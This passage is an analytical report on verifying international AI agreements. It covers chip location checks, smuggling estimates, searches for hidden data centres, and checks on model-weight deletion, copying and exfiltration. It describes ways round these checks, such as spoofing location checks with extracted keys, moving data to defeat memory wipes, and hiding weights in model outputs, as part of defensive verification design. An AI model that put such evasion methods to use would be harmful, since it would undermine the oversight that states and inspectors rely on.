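The time a chip takes to reply to a server sets a maximum distance between them, because the chip's owner can't make a signal travel faster than light. The chip is usually much closer than this maximum, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, that the network is busy or that the owner delayed the reply. The check can therefore show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one.

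More precise location checks need nearby servers and very little unexplained delay. Each extra tenth of a millisecond adds 15 kilometres to the upper bound on a chip's distance from the server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to identify the building a chip is in.

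The worst weakness is that engineers could extract the key from a chip, load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, and send the chip to Shenzhen. The computer would still answer every request on time. If they instead left the key in the chip and forwarded the requests to Shenzhen, the extra journey would take at least 17 milliseconds and the answers would arrive too late.

Good hardware could make extracting keys one chip at a time slow and expensive. But if the manufacturer kept copies of the keys, anyone who obtained them could imitate every chip at once. China would have particular reason to worry about this, since most of the keys would come from American companies. Random visits help here too, because an inspector who goes to the address in Singapore will find a computer imitating the AI chip instead of the chip itself.

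Chips that are switched off don't respond. If 3 per cent of a company's 100,000 chips are in boxes or under repair on a normal day, 3,000 stolen chips could go unnoticed among them for a while.

Nvidia already offers a modest form of chip accounting in its free Fleet Intelligence software, which collects data from servers and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software also checks the hardware's identity cryptographically on newer chips, but not on the H100's generation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses signal delay to estimate location.

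On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no starting date. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but it has disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

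### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make checks on exported chips compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

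The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location check or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's version gave the department up to a year and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating items elsewhere before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is sound. A company that knew the date could also bring missing chips back for the day, much as a state can hide a shortfall at one nuclear store by borrowing material from another.

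The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

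The act has a large gap as a basis for arms control because it covers only chips that leave the United States. It would not help China check the chips in Virginia or help the United States check Huawei's. A treaty would need a registry that covers data centres in both countries and that both could check.

### The chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They call the units chips, but they probably mean H100-equivalents, which count a newer, faster chip as more than one. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a similar total of about 22 million. If the units are H100-equivalents, there would be fewer than 20.2 million physical chips.

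Of the 4.5 million chips in the difference, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners, so the difference should not be read as a count of missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of that million are probably doing ordinary commercial work for owners who had no reason to announce them. But a million H100s is more than three times the number needed for a run at the loosest limit, so the uncertainty is too large for an agreement to ignore.

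The 15.7 million figure also needs some caution, because knowing who bought a chip does not show where it is now, and nobody has inspected these stocks for a treaty. Epoch AI has linked only about 15 per cent of the world total to particular buildings, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources.

### Estimating the smuggling

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would provide about a third of all the computing power in China. The estimate is based on two calculations, one using chips leaving legal channels and the other using chips for sale in China.

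The first starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of this. The total has to come down because some allegations may be false, and go up because some smugglers were never caught:

smuggled = alleged × share that is real / share detected

If 80 per cent of the alleged amount is real, about 226,000 H100-equivalents are left, and everything then depends on the detection rate.

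| Share of smuggling detected | H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the detection rate for chip smuggling is most likely about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a note to the same report gives 10 to 60). The estimate draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a reasonable source, but chip smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders, and no evidence settles which.

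The calculation also needs discounts, because a chip that left legal channels may not have reached China. If only half the Supermicro chips and none of Megaspeed's arrived, the alleged total falls to about 100,000, and a 25 per cent detection rate gives roughly 320,000. After allowing for such doubts, Epoch AI's middle estimate from this approach is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

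The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Journalists have found dozens of dealers, many selling dozens of chips a month and some describing deals for hundreds or thousands. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year, together they would sell 120,000. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would bring the yearly total for all smuggled chips to about 146,000. If 150 dealers each sold 5,000, the same adjustment would give more than 900,000. The full calculation, which covers both years and converts the chips into H100-equivalents, gives a middle estimate of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

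The two results agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some chips that reporters saw on sale may have come from Supermicro. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two calculations, which narrows the range, so it is safer to treat the true uncertainty as somewhat wider. Earlier estimates by the newsletter ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are also broadly similar. They offer only mild support because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

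None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American rules generally allowed this until the Commerce Department moved to restrict it in November 2026 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Even a perfect location check would not reveal this use, because the chips are where they should be.

### If a registry began today

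A registry could work very well for new chips if inspectors had access to every important factory. Suppose the factories made 10 million chips in the first year and inspectors could confirm the records to within 0.5 per cent. At most 50,000 chips could then be missing. That is about a sixth of the number needed for one run at the loosest limit, but enough for more than 170 runs at the strictest limit.

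Chips already sold are much harder to account for. Owners would have to declare their chips, and inspectors could compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. Suppose those records show 20 million chips, inspectors confirm 18.8 million, and owners produce 500,000 dead ones. The other 700,000 might be in a secret data centre, in storage at many different sites, or in landfill. The registry would put an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, as the balance did for plutonium, but would not show where they were.

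Some of those owners might come forward if it were safe. A company that bought smuggled chips is unlikely to register them if it expects to lose them, so an agreement could let owners keep any chips they declared in the first few months. Older chips would still be harder to track, because many lack the security features that the remote checks need. Inspectors would have to visit them more often or attach monitoring equipment.

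If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, those sold before the registry began would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, but many could still be usable. If a million of them were hidden and a tenth of those still working failed each year, 590,000 would remain after five years, enough for two simultaneous runs at the loosest limit. Their owner would need a building with a great deal of electricity and cooling to use them.

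## Searching for undeclared data centres

The difficulty of finding undeclared data centres depends mostly on how small a violation inspectors have to detect. A building running a million H100s would use about 1,300 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce, and would be hard to hide. But the strictest proposal would ban training runs that need only about 290 chips, which would fit in three shipping containers.

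### Three places to look

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into three tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared data centres do no undeclared work, that nobody has added undeclared chips at known sites, and that there are no unknown sites.

Electricity records may be too coarse to reveal an undeclared training run at a known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At the training speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 0.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year. If inspectors' estimate of the electricity needed for its declared work is wrong by 1 per cent, the error could hide nine such runs. Inspectors would need finer records, from the chips themselves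 or from devices that monitor traffic between the chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections. IAEA inspectors compare a plant with its design documents, sometimes during construction, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. The same check could show that a data centre has no unlisted hall full of chips.

Suppose inspectors would catch undeclared work at a declared site 90 per cent of the time, extra chips at a known site 80 per cent of the time, and a separate hidden site 30 per cent of the time. A state that knows this will build the hidden site, so its chance of being caught is about 30 per cent. Raising the detection rate for undeclared work at declared sites from 90 to 99 per cent would not change that chance.

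There are exceptions, because a hidden site may cost too much or a state may split its violation among all three places. If 3,000 undeclared chips would be a serious violation, inspectors should therefore be able to find 1,000 in any one place.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish AI data centres from above: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Cooling is the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the cooling equipment changes with size, rounding the power draw to 1 kilowatt per chip:

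| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings no larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a building is suspicious, though an air conditioner on a container is not.

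Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. The figure comes from a single source, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and four misses are too few to establish a firm limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already do better.

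Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think satellites and other methods could miss a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

False alarms are also a problem. If a program searched images of a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand buildings.

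The 10-megawatt limit will also correspond to more computing power each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. With chips three years newer than the H100, 10 megawatts would run about 41,000 H100-equivalents. Running 10,000 H100-equivalents would take only 2.4 megawatts, less than the largest site Clymer's program missed.

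Infrared images show heat directly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask, though they accept that a determined owner could conceal the cooling. SatVu, which sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can show when a data centre starts running. Its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is doubtful because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

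Satellite images are more dependable for checking a site that someone has already named than for finding an undeclared one. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares company announcements with images of Khazna's site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The announcements and images did not always agree, so inspectors could use images to test a state's declaration of what it has built and when.

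### What public searching has found

Epoch AI has linked about 3 million AI chips, 15 per cent of the world's total, to particular buildings. It starts with public databases, news and permits, then confirms the details in satellite images taken over time. Its tracker, *Data Centers*, covers the largest sites, so the other 85 per cent of chips are not necessarily hidden. Many are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to map.

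404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that it will miss obscure sites and that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. Four sites of almost 100 megawatts each would hold enough H100s for a 100-day run at the loosest proposed limit.

### Electricity and construction records

An AI data centre often uses a large and nearly constant amount of electricity, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could look for this pattern.

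A search for 10-megawatt sites would produce a manageable number of candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably too low because it omits many company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other American businesses use that much power.

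Combining electricity records with images works better than using either alone. Suppose each method flags 80 per cent of hidden data centres and 2 per cent of innocent buildings. In a region with 100,000 buildings, one method would produce about 2,000 false leads. If inspectors pursued only buildings that both methods flagged, they would have about 40 false leads, but their chance of flagging a given hidden site would fall to 64 per cent. This assumes the two methods fail independently, which is less likely when a state is trying to defeat both. A state could also withhold the records or generate power off the grid.

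Construction also leaves records, because a data centre needs transformers, generators and cooling plant, and the suppliers know where they delivered them. Customs officers could look for imports that exceed what a country's declared sites need. Wasil and colleagues point to the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of American defence equipment before and after delivery.

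Even honest companies' data centres can be hard to find. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, which sells such data, explains that the United States has no public list of planned data centres and that developers often work through holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still found more than 500 planned sites, but a secret government project would have no reason to file a public permit.

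### Inspecting on suspicion

Inspectors can recognise an AI data centre as soon as they enter it, but someone has to identify the building as suspicious first. For this reason, Baker and colleagues class inspections for undeclared clusters as only a supplement to stronger methods. They also class satellite images and supplier information as supplements.

Without leads, inspectors are unlikely to find an undeclared data centre by visiting buildings at random. If a country had 5,000 buildings that could hold a 1,000-chip site, and one of them did, inspectors who visited 240 at random would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year.

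Sensors placed near a suspected building could pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, even if the building is underground. Because the sensors only work at close range, they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

### The first method to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a computing limit into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will be the first of these problems to become unmanageable.

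They reason that inspectors can monitor a known chip whether it sits in a hall with 100,000 others or in a cupboard. Inspectors can also track new chips from the factory, even if a violation requires only a few. If monitoring fails, the authorities can shut down a known site or halt production. None of these measures works on a site that inspectors have not found, and smaller sites are harder to find because they resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings.

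The ranking is convincing, but it makes the first two problems look easier than they are. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the controls successfully and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A state could refuse to shut down a known data centre. Other governments would at least know it had refused, whereas they may never learn of a hidden site.

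The proposed limits show how soon the problem would arise. This table is based on 100-day training runs at the speed assumed earlier and, for limits on operations per second, on the H100's top speed of about 990 trillion.

| Proposed rule | H100s at the limit | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02 MW |
| Licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 | 0.13 MW |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 MW |
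| Licence above 10¹⁸ operations a second | 1,000 | 1.3 MW |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 3.8 MW |
| Ban above 10¹⁹ operations a second | 10,000 | 13 MW |
| Ban above 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 380 MW |

A site at the limit would draw less than 10 megawatts under five of these eight rules, so satellites might already miss it. The first and third rules come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty. Its strict limit is lower than the computation used to train some models already released, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 16-chip rule provides a useful margin, since 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations.

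Better algorithms would make the search harder still. Suppose they halve the computing power needed for a dangerous model each year (an invented rate) while chips become 1.6 times more efficient. The electricity needed would fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. A run that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need about 10 megawatts in two years and 1 megawatt in four. Governments could lower the legal limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites. The draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, to slow the fall in computing power needed.

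Distributed training also weakens the search, because many small sites can share one run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that splitting a run this way will soon reduce efficiency only slightly, so its proposals have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If that assumption is right, even a run at the loosest limit would not need a site big enough for satellites to detect reliably.

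The draft treaty already forbade unmonitored chips from working together over a network, but inspectors who found a small group of chips might not be able to prove it was part of a larger one. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the treaty, proposes also limiting the total memory of an unmonitored group. With this limit, a secret distributed training run costs nearly twice as much and needs five times as many sites in the paper's simulations. These figures are extrapolated from smaller experiments, and MIRI had not published the full study when it announced them.

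### Chips and people instead of buildings

Baker and colleagues reply that some methods do not depend on the size of a building. If inspectors have tracked every chip since it left the factory, they will notice that 3,000 are missing whether those chips are in one hall or a hundred garages. Employees can also report a small site as easily as a large one.

The reply works well against a large violation that a state has split among many small sites. A hundred sites with three technicians each would involve 300 people, so a leak would be about as likely as from a single building with 300 staff. MIRI expects a large secret training network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one.

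Whistleblowing works less well when the whole violation is small. If each person had the 0.1 per cent yearly chance of talking assumed earlier, a single site staffed by ten people would have only a 3 per cent chance of a leak in three years. A run at the draft treaty's strict limit would also need far fewer sites than the network MIRI describes. Baker and colleagues accept that whistleblowers are unlikely to be reliable against small-scale use, and designed their system for thousands of chips working for months.

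Tracking also can't cover chips that disappeared before it began. To find existing chips, the draft treaty would rely on police and intelligence agencies. Police can obtain warrants, seize company records and search buildings without negotiating with a foreign government. They are probably best placed to find chips that private owners have hidden, but they are no help when their own government is hiding the chips.

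### Borrowing inspection rights

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for use on AI. One of the easiest to copy is the agency's database of public information, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent. Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them. That obstacle is political, since data-centre operators presumably know what equipment they have. An AI agreement would also need rules on who may demand to see a building.

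Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In 95 per cent of cases under two-state treaties, the parties inspected each other. Multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors about half the time. For a worldwide AI treaty, they propose a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would also borrow from the nuclear test-ban monitoring body and its continuously running network of 337 facilities.

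The AI organisation would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. An automatic rule would also spare states the embarrassment of accusing another state and finding nothing.

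The rule for flagging sites would have to be very accurate. If the organisation tested data from 10,000 sites every week with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would have about 520 false alarms a year, more than twice the OPCW's normal number of industrial inspections. It could raise the threshold for an alarm to reduce that number, but it would then miss more violations. It also could not use data on known sites to find a data centre that had its own power supply and used chips missing from the records.

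An automatic trigger would not guarantee inspectors access either. A state could refuse an automated demand, as North Korea refused the IAEA's demand in 1993. The state would find it harder to dismiss the demand as a rival's accusation, but other governments would still have to decide how to respond. MIRI also relies on challenge inspections to expose distributed training, although under the draft treaty the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site.

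Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that AI chips, unlike sarin, have civilian uses, and the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI methods change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. Recruiting inspectors would also be hard, because senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000.

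Some older treaties between two states forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding things from them. An AI agreement could easily adopt a similar rule. Deliberately disguising a data centre would then be a violation, even if no one yet knew what was inside.

### Secrecy and sovereignty

Wasil and colleagues expect governments to object to on-site inspections as an intrusion on their privacy and sovereignty. How much intrusion governments accept will depend on how much they distrust each other and fear AI. A government may be least willing to open the data centres that most worry its rivals, because its military or intelligence services use them. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

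Baker and colleagues think that declaring the locations of data centres is less sensitive than declaring what they do, since the list would contain no models or algorithms. They accept that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. However, governments that have seen Iran's declared nuclear sites bombed since 2025 may not want to hand over such a list.

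Harack and colleagues propose putting specialised monitoring hardware in data centres and building a jointly checked facility that could test declarations without revealing the underlying data. They judge that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious work. Until then, inspectors at a military data centre might have to settle for counting the chips and comparing them with the registry, while the host kept the screens covered and the storage disconnected. They would learn whether the site held unregistered chips, but not what the military was training on the registered ones.

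## Model weights: what can be verified about a file that copies freely

An agreement might restrict particular models as well as hardware, for example by requiring a state to delete a model or keep it inside a guarded building. Counting a military's chips would not show which models it has, so inspectors would have to check claims about model weights. A model made of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The hardware company Amodo Design took about 95 minutes to fill a one-terabyte drive, according to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*.

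Material balances cannot detect the copying of model weights. If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store of 100, inspectors will find 92, whereas copying a model leaves the original on its drive. Inspectors can confirm that a declared file is the right one by comparing its hash with the hash in the declaration, but this doesn't show whether copies exist.

A party could make four different claims about a model's weights:

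- No copy exists anywhere.
- This device holds no copy.
- No copy has left this facility.
- No copy is running on a large scale.

### No copy exists

Inspectors who watch a state delete a model from all its declared servers still can't tell whether an engineer has a backup at home, just as inspecting a bunker doesn't show whether weapons are hidden in a barn.

Searching for the backup would hardly help. Inspectors could examine only a tiny share of the world's drives, and they might not recognise the file if they found it. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and an encrypted file looks like random data to anyone without the key. If inspectors examined 1 per cent of the possible hiding places and had a 10 per cent chance of recognising the file, an empty search would lower their estimate of the chance that a backup exists from 50 per cent to 49.97 per cent.

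An insider could reveal a copy of a model, but silence from any number of insiders wouldn't prove that no copy exists. An agreement can therefore require a state to delete a model, and inspectors can watch the deletion, but they can't verify that every copy is gone.

### This device holds no copy

Inspectors can verify much more when they have a single machine in front of them. Perito and Tsudik's 2010 paper *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* describes a way to prove that a device has erased its memory. The inspectors send the device enough random data to fill its memory, then demand all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns everything has no room for anything else. If it had kept 100 bits of old data, it would have had to guess 100 of the random bits, with a chance of about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting them all right.

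The inspectors can also check a sample of the storage locations. If a server with 15 terabytes of storage is hiding a one-terabyte model, about one location in 15 will lack the right data. Checking 100 locations at random gives a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones.

The proof works only if the memory has a known size and nobody has altered the device. Perito and Tsudik assumed both because they wanted to clear malicious software from small devices such as sensors. They note that no software test can succeed against altered hardware. A state could add a drive to a server without the inspectors knowing, so someone has to look inside the server.

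Perito and Tsudik also assumed that the device got no outside help. With help, a server could keep the model, store the random data on a neighbouring machine, and fetch the answers when asked. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues address this in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) by timing the replies, much as a trusted server would when checking a chip's location. Inside a data centre, the differences in timing are very small. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya estimates that reading a server's own working memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. He knows of no demonstration that inspectors can tell the two apart over a network.

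Sending the random data can also be slow. Amodo Design estimates that it would take two to three hours for a rack of servers with 500 terabytes. Bursuc and colleagues propose sending a short random seed instead, from which the device calculates data to fill its memory. A cheat could then delete some of the data and recalculate it on demand, so the method uses values that take too long to recalculate before the reply is due. In Amodo Design's tests, the processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for a reply, so the company used values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate.

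The company has wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and has tested the method on H200 hardware. From these tests it estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's newer GB200 servers would take 43 minutes, or about 24 hours if its disks are included. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several other methods and finds that one erases only a small fraction of the memory.

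Inspectors have to wipe all the connected machines at once, because a state could otherwise move the model from one to another ahead of them, as it could with borrowed drums of uranium. Amodo Design expects to leave less than about a gigabyte unwiped on each machine, mostly for the software that runs it. A gigabyte is a thousandth of the model, so a thousand servers with a gigabyte free on each could hold all of it in pieces.

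A successful test of a wipe shows that the device held no copy of the model at that moment. Its owner could reload the model from another drive the next day, so a wipe is most useful where inspectors also control what comes into the building.

### No copy has left this facility

To verify that no copy has left, inspectors need to be on site before training starts. The model's weights begin as random numbers, which are useless to a thief, but developers regularly save partly trained versions, and the later ones may be almost as good as the finished model. Inspectors would have to guard the building, record a hash of every saved version, search people for drives and monitor every cable.

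Inspectors would also have to watch the weights without a break to verify that no one has copied them. When a seal on a uranium cylinder fails, inspectors can restore the count by weighing the uranium again, but if guards leave a data centre unwatched for two hours, no later measurement can show whether someone made a copy. It is already too late to verify that no copies exist of any model that a company trained before inspectors arrived.

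If a thief can't carry the weights out of the building, they have to send them over the network, and a limit on outgoing data makes that slow. The table assumes that the thief uses the entire limit and that nobody notices.

| Outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 1 day |
| 5 gigabytes a day | 200 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days |
| 1 kilobit a second (11 megabytes a day) | About 250 years |

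Storing each number in half a byte would halve these times but usually reduce quality. Even so, after 500 days newer models would probably be better than the stolen one.

A limit of 1 gigabyte a day might suit a research model that few people use, but a popular chatbot sends out far more in answers, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking answers by running the model again. A model picks its words partly at random, but a checker who knows the prompt and the starting number for the random choices can predict the answer almost exactly. A thief who changes words to carry hidden data will cause mismatches. Tiny rounding differences between computers also cause a few mismatches, so a thief can still hide some data. On one model, the method limited this to less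 than 0.5 per cent of the data sent. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some very slow leaks still went undetected for 250 answers. According to the paper, such a slow rate could hold back the theft of a whole model but would not protect a small secret such as a password.

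Rinberg and colleagues considered a company defending itself against a thief who has broken into its servers. Under an arms-control agreement, the owner itself may be sending out a copy of the weights, so inspectors can't leave the checking to the owner. But the owner won't let foreign inspectors read its traffic.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for this situation. It hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre and gives the inspectors only the hashes, while the owner stores the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data inside a protected facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the owner has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

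Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because simple glass splitters in the optical fibre give both sides the same signal. This lets the owner confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites their address labels, since someone could otherwise hide information in either.

The design covers only cables, so guards still have to watch the doors. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and holds as much data as the cable would carry in 1,000 days at 1 gigabyte a day.

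### No copy is running on a large scale

A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 of them, and a data centre with 10,000 could run about 770 copies at once. Inspectors who can't find a stolen file may still be able to check the large data centres where it would be most useful.

An agreement would do this best by listing the permitted models. If it only banned certain models, an owner could retrain one slightly and claim it was new. With a list of permitted models, any other model at a monitored site is a violation, just as an untagged missile would be under Fetter and Garwin's scheme.

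Cankaya's proposed system records traffic in the same way as the gateway. The operator also keeps a log of which model produced each answer. When inspectors choose an answer to check, the operator gives the prompt and the model to three small groups of computers in a sealed room. The operator trusts one group, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group runs the model again, and the room releases a result only if all three agree. The computers that do the heavy calculation never receive the original answer, so a corrupted one can't repeat it. If the operator used a different model from the one in the log, the new answer won't match the original.

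The number of checks inspectors need depends much more on how small a share of cheating they want to find than on the size of the data centre.

| Share of answers from an unlisted model | Chance of detection with 300 checks | With 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

An honest operator's answers must match exactly, or rounding errors will look like cheating. Cankaya says this is possible if the operator records its hardware, its software and how many requests it processed together. He has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights, 1/250 the size of the one in this example.

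Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, because the operator could prove which model it ran without revealing the weights. But they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through about 2,000 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take the chip four weeks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes, but they detect only a model that behaves very differently from the declared one, so a lightly retrained copy might pass.

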